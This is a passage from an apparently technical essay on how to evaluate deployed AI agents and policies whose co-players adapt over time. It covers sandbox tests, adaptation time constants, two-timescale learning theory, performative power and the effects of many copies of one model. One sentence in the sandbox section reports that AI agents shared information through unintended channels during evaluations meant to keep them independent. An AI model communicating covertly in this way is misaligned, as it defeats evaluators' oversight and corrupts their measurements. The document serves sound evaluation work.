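Edits are a poor measure of adaptation because rewording a skill may change none of an agent's bids, while adding a single rule may change them all. Zhang and colleagues instead measured behaviour by asking the agents for bids on a fixed set of valuations. An evaluator can do the same in a sandbox, a closed copy of the deployment environment where co-players can adapt through the channels they will have after release. The evaluator introduces the new policy at a known time, keeps it in place, and records at regular intervals how far the co-players' answers have moved from their original ones. Zhang and colleagues gave the agents a neutral memory when asking for bids, which isolates the effect of the skills. To capture all adaptation, the agents should keep their real memories.

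A second sandbox, in which the old policy stays in use, shows how much the co-players would have changed anyway. Some of that change is noise. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), four small language models played repeated games and changed their move from one round to the next 63.8 percent of the time on average. This fell to 18.9 percent when they could exchange a one-sentence message before playing. With so much switching, a change in average behaviour may only reflect greater randomness. The two sandboxes also have to be separate. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) reports that AI agents have shared information through unintended channels in evaluations meant to keep them independent.

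Brown and MacKay used a similar comparison on real prices. They recorded five large online retailers' prices for allergy medicines every hour for about a year and a half. To see whether the fastest retailers reacted to a slow one, they compared weeks in which the slow retailer changed a product's price with weeks in which it could have done so but didn't. In the 72 hours after a change, one fast retailer made about 0.8 more price changes than it otherwise would have, and another made 0.3 more. The first typically made 5.7 changes in 72 hours regardless, so without the comparison weeks, its ordinary repricing could have been mistaken for a reaction.

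Once the evaluator has subtracted the background change, the curve to fit is the exponential one from the pricing problem:

distance at time t = D × (1 − exp(−t/τ))

where D is the eventual shift and τ is the time constant (1/k in the earlier formulas). Suppose the rival has cut its price by 0.354 after one month and by 0.608 after two. It moved 0.254 in the second month, which is 72 percent of its movement in the first. On this curve, each month's movement is a constant fraction of the previous month's, and that fraction equals exp(−1/τ) with τ in months. The time constant is therefore −1/ln(0.72), or about three months, and the eventual cut is 0.354/(1 − 0.72), or about 1.25.

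Small changes in the readings can greatly change estimates from a short record. If the second reading had been 0.65 instead of 0.608, the calculation would have given a time constant of 5.6 months and an eventual cut of 2.16. Both fits match the first month exactly, but after a year the original fit predicts a cut of 1.23 and the new one predicts 1.91. Early readings mainly determine the ratio D/τ, the co-players' initial speed, which is enough to predict outcomes over a horizon much shorter than the time constant. For a longer horizon, the evaluator has to keep recording until the movement has clearly slowed, ideally for about three time constants, when 95 percent of the shift is complete.

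A co-player that learns from encounters may need 50 of them to adapt, however long they take. At ten encounters a week with the new policy in the sandbox, it would adapt in five weeks, but if release raises the rate to 50 an hour, it would adapt in one hour. The evaluator should therefore record the number of encounters as well as the dates, and use the expected rate of encounters after release to estimate how long adaptation will take.

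When the co-players are people, a sandbox may be impractical, but past changes can be used instead. Uber changed fares at different times in different cities, which let Hall and colleagues estimate the effect of a fare change in each of the following 25 weeks. They found no sign that earnings were already on a different course in the 15 weeks before each change. A 1 percent fare increase raised hourly earnings by about 0.6 percent in the first week after the change and by 0.1 percent in week 8. If the effect was shrinking exponentially towards zero, the time constant was about four weeks. But the study separately estimated a lasting effect of 0.07 percent, and if earnings were settling there, the time constant was closer to two and a half weeks. The time constant is sensitive to the assumed end point because the week-8 figure is so close to it.

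### Delayed and threshold reactions

The exponential curve assumes that co-players start adapting immediately. In the Uber data, hourly earnings jumped at once, but the share of time that drivers spent with passengers didn't change in the first week. By week 8 it had fallen by about 1 percent for each 1 percent increase in fares. An evaluator who tracked only this share for a week would have found no adaptation.

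Fixed schedules have the same effect. Two of Brown and MacKay's retailers changed prices only once a week, just after midnight on Sunday. A test from Monday to Saturday would have found no reaction from them, however large the change. A test should last longer than the co-players' longest review cycle, which their operators may be willing to disclose.

A delay also distorts the estimate when the test is long enough to capture the reaction. Suppose the rival waits one month and then adapts with its usual time constant of three months. It cuts its price by 0.608 after three months and by 1.014 after six. Fitting the curve to those two readings gives a time constant of 7.4 months and an eventual cut of 1.83, so the rival seems to adapt much more slowly than it does and to be heading for a much larger cut. More frequent readings would reveal the mistake. On an exponential curve, each month's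 change is smaller than the last, so a month with no change followed by a month with a large change points to a delay. The evaluator can then estimate the delay separately and start the curve at the first real change.

Thresholds are harder to spot, because a co-player that ignores a small change looks the same as one that never adapts. The acceptance rule in Zhang and colleagues' auction creates such a threshold. Against three rivals that bid 90 percent of their valuations, a bidder that also bids 90 percent earns an average of 0.020 per auction. It would earn 0.029 by bidding 75 percent, a gain of 0.009, which is above the required 0.005. A bidder already at 80 percent would gain only 0.001 by dropping to 75 percent, so the rule would reject the change unless sampling error made the gain look larger.

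For this reason, the evaluator should repeat the experiment with larger changes. If co-players respond in proportion, doubling the change doubles D and leaves τ the same. If D more than doubles, or τ becomes much shorter, the response depends on the size of the change, and the estimate from small changes doesn't apply to larger ones. The rival from the earlier example that matches only price cuts of more than 1 would not react to trial cuts of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but would match the planned cut of 1.25. The trials should therefore include the change the firm intends to make and at least one larger change, in case the deployer later goes further.

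### Populations with mixed speeds

Of Brown and MacKay's five retailers, two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily and two weekly. No single time constant describes such a group well, and the error from using one is largest soon after release.

Suppose 20 percent of co-players adapt with a time constant of one day and 80 percent with a time constant of 100 days, and that all of them eventually move the same distance. After t days, the share of the total shift that has happened is

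0.2 × (1 − exp(−t)) + 0.8 × (1 − exp(−t/100))

| Days after release | Share of the shift completed | Prediction from a single 100-day constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 1% |
| 5 | 24% | 5% |
| 30 | 41% | 26% |
| 100 | 71% | 63% |
| 300 | 96% | 95% |

After five days, the fast group has almost finished adapting and contributes 20 percentage points, while the slow group contributes 4, for a total shift of 24 percent. An evaluator who assumed that everyone was slow would expect about a fifth of that. Averaging works no better here than it did for the two groups of rivals. The average of the two time constants, about 80 days, gives a shift of 6 percent by day five, and the average of the two rates gives 65 percent.

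A short test can produce the opposite mistake. By day five, the total is growing by less than one percentage point a day, so the co-players seem to have settled. An evaluator who stopped there might mistake the 24 percent for the whole shift, even though three quarters of the shift is still to come.

The model that Brown and colleagues built for lenders and loan applicants can describe such a population. In one version, the population is split into k equal groups, where the first responds to the lender's current model, the second to the previous one, and so on. After the lender changes its model, another group catches up each round, so the population moves in k equal steps instead of along an exponential curve. In another version, the whole population adapts gradually, as in the parking model. With a time constant of one day, it completes 63 percent of the remaining shift each day, and with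 a time constant of 100 days, it completes 1 percent. The example in the table combines the two versions, with a different share for each group.

Later shifts then depend on which co-players have already moved. A total shift of 24 percent after five days could also come from a uniform population with a time constant of about 18 days. That population would move another 4 percentage points on the sixth day, while the mixed population would move less than 1. The simplest way to tell the two populations apart is to record each co-player separately, group those with similar speeds, and estimate a time constant for each group.

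The groups should also be weighted by how much they affect the score, which may differ from their share of co-players. If the fast 20 percent of co-players handle 60 percent of the deployed policy's transactions, and each transaction matters equally to the score, the relevant shift after five days is 62 percent, not 24. Fast co-players may well have more effect on the score, because speed often comes from better information or more resources. In a simulation by Brown and colleagues with three groups of borrowers, the quickest group received 2.37 percent more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds, although all three groups started with identical data.

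Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a lender has no clear way to verify that its applicants follow a fixed response rule. The same limit applies to a measured time constant. If a co-player that reprices weekly installs software that reacts within the hour, the old estimate no longer applies, even if the policy under test hasn't changed.

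## How large the difference in speed must be

A rival that takes three months to adjust is slow for a firm that changes its price every week but fast for a firm with a five-year contract. If the policy is fixed after release, the evaluator should compare the co-players' time constant with the horizon. If the deployed system keeps learning, its learning speed also matters, and two sides adapting to each other can behave in ways that neither would alone.

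### Slow, fast and comparable co-players

In the pricing problem, the frozen test predicted a profit of 28.13 at the new price. A settled test sets the rival's price to what it will eventually charge, which is 3.75 if it matches the whole cut, and predicts a profit of 23.44. Mean profit over the horizon lies between the two. The table shows the error of each prediction for a rival with a time constant of three months.

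| Horizon | Horizon in time constants | Frozen test too high by | Settled test too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 0.1 | 0.23 | 4.46 |
| 6 weeks | 0.5 | 1.00 | 3.69 |
| 3 months | 1 | 1.72 | 2.96 |
| 14 months | 4.65 | 3.69 | 1.00 |
| 30 months | 10 | 4.22 | 0.47 |

A firm that can tolerate an error of 1 can use the frozen test for horizons up to six weeks and the settled test for horizons of 14 months or more. Between those limits, neither test is accurate enough.

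The same three bands exist for other co-players. If they need much longer than the horizon to adapt, a frozen test works. If they adapt much faster, the evaluator should score the policy against their settled responses, because the frozen score describes only the first few days. If they take about as long as the horizon, neither test works. The boundaries between the bands depend on how much error is tolerable. In this example the two tests' errors always add up to 4.69, so a firm that could tolerate an error of 2.35 would have at least one usable test at any horizon.

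In the middle band, an evaluator who knows the time constant can sometimes predict mean profit by interpolating between the settled and frozen test scores. At a horizon of three months, the mean profit of 26.40 lies 63 percent of the way from the settled figure to the frozen one. Interpolation works here because the rival moves steadily towards a fixed price. If the firm's pricing agent keeps changing its own price, the rival's target also moves, and no fixed mixture of the two scores predicts the profit correctly.

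### Treating one side as fixed and the other as settled

Two-timescale analysis is the standard way to study two sides that learn at different speeds. Let x be the policy of the slow side and y the policy of the fast side. The analysis has two steps:

1. Hold x fixed and find the policy λ(x) where y ends up. This causes little error because x barely moves while y adapts.
2. Follow x on the assumption that y always equals λ(x). This causes little error because y catches up after each small change in x.

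When one side adapts much faster than the other, the analysis is easier because it only has to track one side at a time. A frozen test treats the co-players as the slow side and holds them fixed, while a settled test treats them as the fast side and measures outcomes after they have adapted.

Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, analysed this procedure for learners that take small, noisy steps. In step n, the two sides update as follows:

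x ← x + aₙ × (g(x, y) + noise)

y ← y + bₙ × (h(x, y) + noise)

Here g and h are the average directions in which the two sides move, and aₙ and bₙ are their step sizes. Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, restates the conditions for the analysis to be valid:

- A small change in x or y changes g and h by at most a fixed multiple of that change.
- The noise averages zero given everything that has happened so far, and its variance grows no faster than the squares of x and y.
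- The step sizes shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, while the sum of their squares is finite. The ratio aₙ/bₙ goes to zero.
- Both x and y stay bounded.
- For each fixed x, the fast process has a unique stable limit λ(x), and this limit changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in x.
- When y equals λ(x) throughout, the slow process has a unique limit x*, which it reaches from any starting point.

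Under these conditions, with probability one, the slow side converges to x* and the fast side to λ(x*). If the fast side had several possible limits for the same x, the slow side's direction would depend on which limit the fast side had reached. The result in Borkar's later paper would then determine only a set of possible paths for the slow side.

The condition on the ratio is the hardest to apply to a deployment. If aₙ = 1/n and bₙ = 1/n^0.6, the fast side takes steps 16 times as large as the slow side's after 1,000 updates and 100 times as large after 100,000. Because the ratio grows without limit, an evaluator can't use the theorem to determine whether a ratio of 10 is enough. Real co-players don't keep getting faster relative to the deployer. If a seller reprices daily and a buyer retrains monthly, the ratio stays at about 30.

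Lamouri, Baudry and Gast (2026), in *The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes*, deal with this case. If the slow side always takes steps of size a and the fast side steps of size b, the error never disappears. Once the effect of the starting point has faded, the mean squared error is at most of the order of

b + (a/b)²

The first term comes from noise, which the fast side never averages out because its steps don't shrink. The second arises because the fast side's target keeps moving. The fast side trails it by a distance roughly proportional to a/b, the inverse of the speed ratio, and because the error is squared, the term depends on (a/b)². Each term also has a constant that depends on the problem. Without that constant, the second term is 0.01 at a speed ratio of 10 and 0.0001 at a ratio of 100.

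More separation therefore helps only up to a point. With b = 0.01, the two terms are equal at a ratio of 10. Slowing the slow side further shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged, and Lamouri and colleagues give an example in which an error of that order remains. They also assume that the fast side has a single limit and is always pulled towards it with at least a minimum strength. Their formula describes the approximation's accuracy when that pull exists, but it can't show whether two particular learners will settle.

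### A game with a threshold

A small game shows what can go wrong when the speeds are too close. One player chooses x to make the following quantity as small as possible, and the other chooses y to make it as large as possible:

f(x, y) = −x²/2 + 2xy − y²/4

The function f can be read as the deployer's cost, x as the deployed policy and y as the co-player's behaviour. Both x and y start at zero, where the cost is zero. If the deployer moves to x = 1 and the co-player stays at 0, the cost is −0.5, so a test against a fixed co-player shows an improvement. But the co-player does best where the derivative of f with respect to y, 2x − y/2, is zero, which is at y = 4x. With x = 1, that is y = 4, and the cost is −0.5 + 8 − 4 = 3.5.

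The improvement also disappears quickly. If x stays at 1 and y approaches 4 exponentially, the cost becomes positive when the co-player has completed only 6.5 percent of its shift. The average cost since release becomes positive after 0.14 time constants, or about 12 days for a co-player with a time constant of three months. In the pricing problem, the price cut remained worthwhile on average for 2.8 time constants, because the loss from the rival's full reaction was one and a half times the initial gain. Here the loss is eight times the gain. Co-players have to adapt more slowly when the loss from their reaction is larger relative to the gain.

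Now let both players learn. The deployer adjusts x in the direction that lowers the cost, the co-player adjusts y in the direction that raises it, and the co-player's learning rate is s times the deployer's:

rate of change of x = x − 2y

rate of change of y = s × (2x − y/2)

Both rates are zero at x = y = 0, so the players can rest there. To find out whether they return after a small disturbance, write the coefficients as a matrix with rows (1, −2) and (2s, −s/2). A two-variable system of this kind returns to rest exactly when the trace of the matrix is negative and its determinant is positive. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries:

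trace = 1 − s/2

determinant = 1 × (−s/2) − (−2) × 2s = 3.5s

The determinant is positive for every positive s. The trace is negative only if s is greater than 2, so the rest point is stable only if the co-player learns more than twice as fast as the deployer.

The two parts of the trace explain why. With y fixed at zero, x moves away from zero at a rate of 1, because every step away lowers the cost. With x fixed, y approaches its best response at a rate of s/2. The rest point is stable when the co-player's rate, s/2, exceeds the deployer's rate of 1. An evaluator who measured time constants would observe s/2 rather than the learning rate, so a threshold of 2 in learning rates is a threshold of 1 in the measured rates.

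If y always equalled 4x, the rate of change of x would be x − 8x = −7x, so x would decay to zero at rate 7. The next table compares this two-timescale prediction with what happens at finite speed ratios.

| Co-player's learning rate relative to the deployer's | Behaviour near zero |
|---|---|
| 1 | Circles outwards, each turn 2.3 times as large as the last |
| 2 | Circles forever at the same distance |
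| 4 | Circles inwards, each turn 43% as large as the last |
| 60 | Returns without circling, at a rate of 14 |
| 200 | Returns without circling, at a rate of 7.7 |

A ratio just above 2 is enough for stability, but the prediction is still wrong by a factor of two at a ratio of 60 and comes within 10 percent only at about 200. At that ratio, the co-player settles at a rate of 100, about 13 times as fast as x moves. An evaluator should therefore require a larger difference in speed to forecast outcomes from a settled test than to show that the system will settle.

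### The finite-ratio theorem

Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, show that such thresholds exist in a class of games. They study two players with exactly opposed interests who both learn by following gradients. One of their examples, which has two variables per player and includes the same squared terms as the game above, also has a threshold of 2.

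Fiez and Ratliff prove that, provided the relevant second derivatives are not degenerate, a rest point is stable at every speed ratio above some finite threshold if and only if it is a strict local minmax equilibrium. They also give a method for calculating the threshold. At a strict local minmax equilibrium, any small change by the fast player makes that player worse off, and any small change by the slow player makes the slow player worse off once the fast player has responded. The rest point in the example is such an equilibrium, because −y²/4 is largest at y = 0 and the cost after the co-player's response is 3.5x², which is smallest at x = 0.

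Such a point need not be an equilibrium in the sense used so far, where no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. At x = y = 0, the deployer would gain by moving if the co-player stayed put. The move is bad only because the co-player would react quickly. In these games, a point where each player would lose by moving alone is stable at any speed ratio. The threshold matters when the deployer would move away if the co-player didn't react.

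A second theorem concerns rest points that are stable when both players learn at the same rate but are not minmax equilibria. It shows that these points become unstable once the ratio of the learning rates exceeds some finite value. A simulation with equal learning rates can therefore settle in a state that the deployed system would leave if its co-players learned much faster. So a test with adapting co-players should reproduce their relative learning speed as well as their ability to learn.

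The theorems are local, so they describe only what happens after a small disturbance, not whether the players reach the point from far away. They cover only two players, while a deployed agent may face thousands, and they require the players' interests to be exactly opposed, which is rare in markets and on roads. Fiez and Ratliff expect their tools to extend to more players and other games but leave that to later work. Calculating the threshold also requires the second derivatives of both players' payoffs, which an evaluator rarely knows for outside co-players.

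The pricing problem, where the firms' interests partly overlap, has no threshold. If both firms adjust their prices in the direction that raises their own profit, the matrix has rows (−4, 1) and (s, −4s). The trace is −4 − 4s and the determinant is 15s, so the system is stable at every speed ratio s and both prices converge to 3.33. Each firm's profit has a peak for any given price of the other, so neither price diverges when the other is held fixed. The speed ratio affects only how long the prices take to settle and the path they follow.

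### Update frequency and the order of play

Relative speed can also change which outcome the two sides reach. Economists call a player who commits first the leader and one who responds the follower. A leader that understands its position chooses the policy that does best after the follower's response. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that when people adapt to a predictive model, whichever side updates less often, the deployer or the people, becomes the leader.

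Zrnic and colleagues use a spam filter as their running example. When a filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by writing messages that get past it. When the operator retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, their success over the week depends much more on how the filter reacts than on the current filter, so they do best by choosing messages that trigger a favourable reaction. Zrnic and colleagues also cite similar behaviour by ride-sharing drivers, who were observed going offline together, waiting for the platform's algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then coming back.

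In the pricing problem, both firms earn more when either one leads than when neither does, and the follower earns more than the leader. If both firms respond as well as they can, the leader does best to charge 3.57 and its rival responds with 3.39. The leader then earns 22.32 and the follower 23.02. If each firm treats the other's price as given, both end up at 3.33 and earn 22.22 each. But being slow isn't enough to make a firm an effective leader. If it chooses each price with a frozen test, it will still end up at 3.33. To find 3.57, it has to judge each price by the profit it earns after the rival has settled.

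In Zrnic and colleagues' analysis, the slow deployer tries a slightly altered model, waits while people make a number of updates, and uses the resulting loss to choose the next model. With suitable assumptions on the losses, its average performance approaches that of the best leader. If people improve their position by small steps and their loss is sufficiently curved, the number of updates per period can stay fixed. For example, if the curvature varies by a factor of ten and each update closes at least 5 percent of the remaining gap in loss, 45 updates are enough. The proof relies on people continuing from where they stopped in the previous period. If they started from an arbitrary point each time, their incomplete adaptation would worsen the deployer's performance in every period. A test that resets its co-players between rounds can therefore make a workable schedule look too fast.

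Zrnic and colleagues also found cases in which both sides do better when the people lead. In one, a deployer predicts an outcome by linear regression, and people can shift their features by up to a distance B to get a higher prediction. If the true coefficients have length 1 and B is 2, the deployer's loss when it leads is 0.40 above the unavoidable noise, and people gain 0.40 on average. When the people lead, the deployer's loss falls to 0.25 and their gain rises to 0.50. People who know that the deployer will retrain shift their features by only 1, because a larger shift would make it give those features less weight. If B is 1 or less, the order makes no difference. In simulations with a classifier, both sides again did better in some settings when the people led, and in others the order made no difference.

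When the deployer updates its model much faster than its co-players adapt, a test of the current model against fixed co-players can be accurate until the next update. But the co-players are slowly responding to the rule that produces the updates, and testing a single model doesn't measure that response. The evaluator also has to test the update rule, over a period long enough for the co-players to learn how it reacts.

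### Creating a difference in speed

An operator that controls all the agents, such as a fleet of warehouse robots, can create the separation by design, for example by holding policies fixed for agreed periods. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2023), in *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning*, describe an algorithm that does this with exploration phases. Each agent keeps its policy for a whole phase, apart from occasional random actions, and estimates the long-run cost of every action in every situation (the Q-values). Because no agent changes policy during the phase, each one faces a stationary environment, and ordinary single-agent learning gives accurate estimates if the phase is long enough. At the end, an agent whose policy is no longer close to the best may switch to one that is. Each phase is therefore a test against fixed co-players, and its results can be relied on only until the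 phase ends.

In the original version, all agents had to change policy at the same moments. Otherwise, an agent may gather half its data against one co-player policy and half against the next. The usual learning rates make this worse because they shrink over time, so old data keeps too much weight. If an agent has averaged 1,000 observations from before a co-player's change and 50 from after it, the old ones still make up 95 percent of its estimate. With a constant learning rate of 0.05, their weight would fall to 8 percent.

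Yongacoglu and colleagues therefore use constant learning rates. They also give each agent some inertia, a chance of keeping its old policy even when a better one is available, so that agents often change one at a time. If two agents both want to switch and each has a 50 percent chance of keeping its policy, exactly one of them switches half the time. They also limit how much longer one agent's phases can be than another's, because an agent that changes policy too often would keep making the others' estimates inaccurate. With suitable settings, the agents reach an equilibrium with a probability as close to one as desired. The proof covers games in which some sequence of one-at-a-time best responses leads to an equilibrium from any starting point, including games where all agents share the same goal.

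*Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of why taking turns helps. Three agents each receive a noisy reading of the same quantity and multiply it by a weight, and the team's estimate is the average of the three results. An agent's best weight is 2 minus two thirds of the sum of the other two weights. If all three start at 0 and update together, they go to 2, then −0.67, then 2.89, and each swing is a third larger than the last. If they take turns, the first goes to 2, the second to 0.67 and the third to 0.22. In the next round they choose 1.41, 0.91 and 0.45, and they continue towards the best common weight of 0.86.

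Taking turns is slow because only one agent learns at a time. Nekoei and colleagues compromise by letting one agent learn at a fast rate while the others learn at a slower one, and passing the fast rate to the next agent after a set number of steps. This method would become strict turn-taking if the slow rate were zero and ordinary simultaneous learning if the two rates were equal.

Tests of the design covered 12 cooperative tasks, including simulated warehouses and battles in the computer game StarCraft, with scores scaled from 0 to 1. With PPO, a common method that adjusts policies directly, staggered rates raised the mean score from 0.534 to 0.599 and the median from 0.578 to 0.714. With Q-learning, the mean rose from 0.363 to 0.404. Staggered Q-learning also beat strict turn-taking on almost every task.

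Part of the improvement may come from having more settings to tune, since the staggered method has two learning rates and a switching period while the ordinary one has a single learning rate. When each method had 50 tuning trials, staggered Q-learning still did better on 7 of 10 tasks. The experiments therefore support staggering for training cooperating agents that can agree on a schedule, but Nekoei and colleagues did not test it with competing agents.

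A deployer can't set outside co-players' learning rates. It can retest more often, which shortens the horizon and makes a frozen test more accurate, or it can hold its own policy fixed for longer so that the co-players settle between updates. Ray and colleagues analyse the longer hold for co-players that adapt gradually. In their model, the required wait grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy, because each period closes the same fraction of the remaining gap between the co-players' current and settled behaviour.

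The wait can still be more than a year. For one block of Beach Street in San Francisco, they estimated that 95.9 percent of the gap between drivers' current and eventual behaviour remains after each week, which corresponds to a time constant of about 24 weeks. The city's pilot project changed parking prices about every eight weeks, but drivers would have completed only 28 percent of their response in that time. They would need about 72 weeks to complete 95 percent.

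The deployer may not need to wait that long if they account for the response being incomplete. In simulations based on the city's data, Ray and colleagues' algorithms came close to the best price with eight-week intervals. One of them used an estimate of how strongly occupancy eventually responds to price and corrected for the share of the response that had already happened.

Without such a correction, the lag accumulates. Under the pilot's rules, the price rose by 25 cents an hour whenever occupancy was above 80 percent. If it rose by that amount every eight weeks, drivers would eventually behave as if the price were about 63 cents lower than it was just before each increase. An operator that treated occupancy at that point as drivers' full response would underestimate the effect of its prices and could raise them too far.

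## Measuring how much the policy moves its co-players

A frozen test can be accurate even when co-players adapt quickly, if the new policy's footprint is small enough to give them little reason to change. In the pricing problem, the footprint is the price cut of 1.25. On a road, it might be the number of extra cars. How far the co-players move also depends on how strongly they respond to a footprint of a given size. If the rival ignored price cuts, the frozen test would be exact however large the cut.

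### Performative power

*Performative Power* gives a formula for how far a firm can move a population of N participants. Let z(u) describe participant u's current behaviour, and let z_f(u) be the same participant's behaviour if the firm takes action f, such as deploying a new model. The firm's performative power is

P = max over f of (1/N) × Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

The distance measures how much a participant changes, E averages over chance, and the maximum selects the action with the largest average effect. The result depends on whom the population includes and which behaviour z describes. On a video platform, for example, the participants could be viewers and z their viewing time, or creators and z the length and style of their videos. An evaluator should include the co-players who affect the score and choose z to describe the behaviour that affects it.

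A frozen test's error is then at most L × P, by the earlier bound of sensitivity times distance. L is now the sensitivity of each participant's contribution to the average score. An evaluator judging only one policy can replace P with that policy's average distance, which may be much smaller.

The paper uses P to compare two ways of choosing a model. Ordinary learning picks the model with the lowest loss on data the firm has already observed. The firm could instead account for how each model would change the data, and steer people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. After deployment, the model chosen by ordinary learning has a loss at most 4LP above the lowest achievable, so a firm with little power can't do much better with any other choice.

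On average, no action moves participants more than P from where they are now, so the data from any two deployments are at most 2P apart. Scoring a model on data from a past deployment therefore misstates its loss by at most 2LP. At worst, the chosen model looks 2LP better than it is and the best model looks 2LP worse, so the chosen model's loss is at most 4LP higher than the best model's. If the data come from current conditions, as in a frozen test, each error is at most LP and the gap is at most 2LP.

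The guarantee is of little use when power is large. Suppose the firm in the pricing problem can charge anything from 3.75 to 5 and the rival matches in full. P is 1.25 and L is 5, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to 12.5 in profit from choosing a price with a frozen test. The actual loss is 1.56, as profit drops from 25 to 23.44 once the rival has matched.

Measuring the effect of one action gives only a lower bound on P, since another action might have a larger effect. The paper cites a study of search advertising in which an ad got 0.0048 more clicks per view in the first slot than in the second. The click rate in the second slot was 0.0233, so the better position raised the click rate by 21 percent. If each search counts as a participant, and the ads one person sees don't affect what other people click, the search engine's power over clicks is at least 0.0048.

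To rely on a frozen test, an evaluator needs an upper bound on P, which can be derived from the participants' own interests. People won't spend more on adapting to a system than its approval is worth to them over their best alternative. Suppose approval is worth 100, the best alternative is worth 70, and each unit of change in behaviour costs 10. Nobody will move more than 3 units from the behaviour they would choose if the system did not exist. Someone already 3 units away in one direction could move at most 6 units, to 3 units away in the other direction, so P is at most 6.

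### Competition and large populations

Competition usually reduces a firm's power over its customers. In the paper's simplest model, C firms offer a similar service and each participant picks one at random. When one firm changes its policy, the change reaches a given participant with probability 1/C, so the firm has 1/C of a monopolist's power. If a monopolist could move behaviour by 10 units on average, one of 50 equal firms could move it by 0.2.

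A similar argument applies to populations of agents who respond to one another's average behaviour. If one of N agents changes its action from a to a′, the average changes by (a′ − a)/N. With 1,000 agents, a change of one unit moves the average by 0.001, so the other agents have little reason to react. Many frozen tests implicitly rely on this argument when they add a single new agent to a large simulated population.

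The argument assumes that all agents have similar weight. A trader that handles 30 percent of a market's volume has a large influence even if 10,000 others share the rest. It also assumes that co-players respond to the average. If sellers copy one well-known competitor, that competitor's influence doesn't shrink as the market grows. Co-players also have to respond gradually, because a change of 0.001 can matter to one just below a threshold. Feedback among co-players can also amplify a small push. Finally, the agents have to act independently. In the paper's model, colluding firms have their combined power, which equals a monopolist's if all of them collude.

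The number of competitors can therefore be a poor guide to a firm's power. Under different assumptions, the paper shows that two firms are enough to reduce each one's power to zero. In this model, people adjust their features to meet a firm's acceptance threshold and always choose the firm that offers them more. Competition drives both thresholds down to the lowest level at which a firm doesn't lose money. If one firm then raises its threshold, people switch to the other instead of changing their features. The result requires identical services and free switching. It also excludes policies that lose money, so it doesn't cover a firm that subsidises a new agent to win users.

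The pricing problem also has two firms, but there the co-player is the rival firm, which can't escape a price cut by switching to someone else. A firm can therefore have little power over its customers but a great deal over its competitors. An evaluator who measured only customers' behaviour would miss the change in the rival's behaviour, which matters most for profit.

### Copies of one model

Evaluators usually test one copy of a policy, but deployers may release thousands. Suppose 1,000 drivers use a road on which the journey takes 10 + 0.01n minutes, where n is the number of cars, so each journey takes 20 minutes. A second road always takes 22. A developer tests a route-planning controller in one additional car while the other drivers keep to their routes. The controller chooses the first road and arrives in 20.01 minutes, about two minutes sooner than by the second.

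After release, 300 cars that used to take the second road run the controller, and all of them switch to the first. The journey now takes 10 + 0.01 × 1,300 = 23 minutes, a minute longer than on the road they left. This happens before any of the original drivers react, so slow adaptation would not have made the test more accurate. The developer could have found the problem by running the same frozen test with 300 copies at once, because the controller saves time only while there are fewer than 200 copies.

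The 1/N argument fails here because the copies make the same decision from the same information. Like colluding firms, they have the influence of a single large actor, but they need no agreement to act alike. Products from several companies may also behave as one actor if they are built on the same model, so a deployer that counts only its own copies could underestimate the total effect.

Copies don't have to behave identically for this to matter. Suppose 300 copies of a trading agent each buy or sell one share, with equal probability. If they decide independently, most of the orders cancel, and the net order is typically about √300, or 17 shares. If they all follow the same signal, the net order is 300 shares. With a correlation of only 0.1 between any two copies, it is typically √(300 + 300 × 299 × 0.1), or about 96 shares, so weakly correlated copies can have about a third of the influence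 of identical ones.

### Small effects on many people

A policy can also cause substantial harm while barely affecting each co-player. When one more car joins the 1,000 on the first road, it delays each of them by 0.01 minutes. Nobody would change route for that, so the frozen test correctly predicts the newcomer's journey time. But the delays add up to 10 minutes, while the newcomer saves about two minutes.

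A larger population doesn't make the total effect smaller. If the road were wide enough for each car to add only 0.001 minutes to every other driver's trip, and 10,000 drivers used it, one more car would still cause a total delay of 10 minutes. The effect on each person shrinks as 1/N, but the number of people affected grows with N. Performative power is also an average per person, so an evaluator who cares about total harm has to multiply it by the size of the population.

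If the true objective is the travel time of all drivers, the newcomer's own travel time is a poor proxy even though no co-player has adapted. The evaluator can discover this in the frozen test by recording every driver's travel time. With 300 copies, the original drivers would lose 3,000 minutes in total and the copies another 300.

### Displacement among job seekers in France

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) measured harm of this kind in a large field experiment. The French government paid private agencies to give intensive help to young graduates who had been looking for work for at least six months. An ordinary trial would compare graduates who were offered help with graduates who were not. But if the two groups compete for the same jobs, the programme can make the second group worse off, which makes its effect look larger than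 it is.

To measure this, the researchers randomised in two stages. They first assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible job seekers to be offered the programme (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent). They then chose that share of job seekers at random within each market. Comparing people with and without an offer in the same market gives the result of an ordinary trial. Comparing people without an offer in markets that had the programme with people in markets that did not gives the displacement.

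Among graduates who were out of work at the start, those with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely than their neighbours without one to have a long-term job eight months later. But those neighbours were 2.1 points less likely to have a long-term job than job seekers in markets without the programme. Compared with job seekers in those markets, graduates with an offer were only 0.3 points more likely to have a long-term job, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. In weak labour markets, the advantage over neighbours was 6.6 points, but the neighbours' loss was 7.7, so on these estimates even people with offers did slightly worse than they would have without the programme.

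Crépon and colleagues also estimated the effects per 1,000 participants. Comparing participants with their neighbours suggests that 57 found long-term jobs because of the programme, but allowing for displacement reduces this to 36. Among the roughly 2,300 eligible people in the same areas who did not take part, 48 missed out on jobs. The programme thus appears to have reduced the number of people in jobs across both groups by 12, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. By twelve months, the participants' advantage over their neighbours had disappeared.

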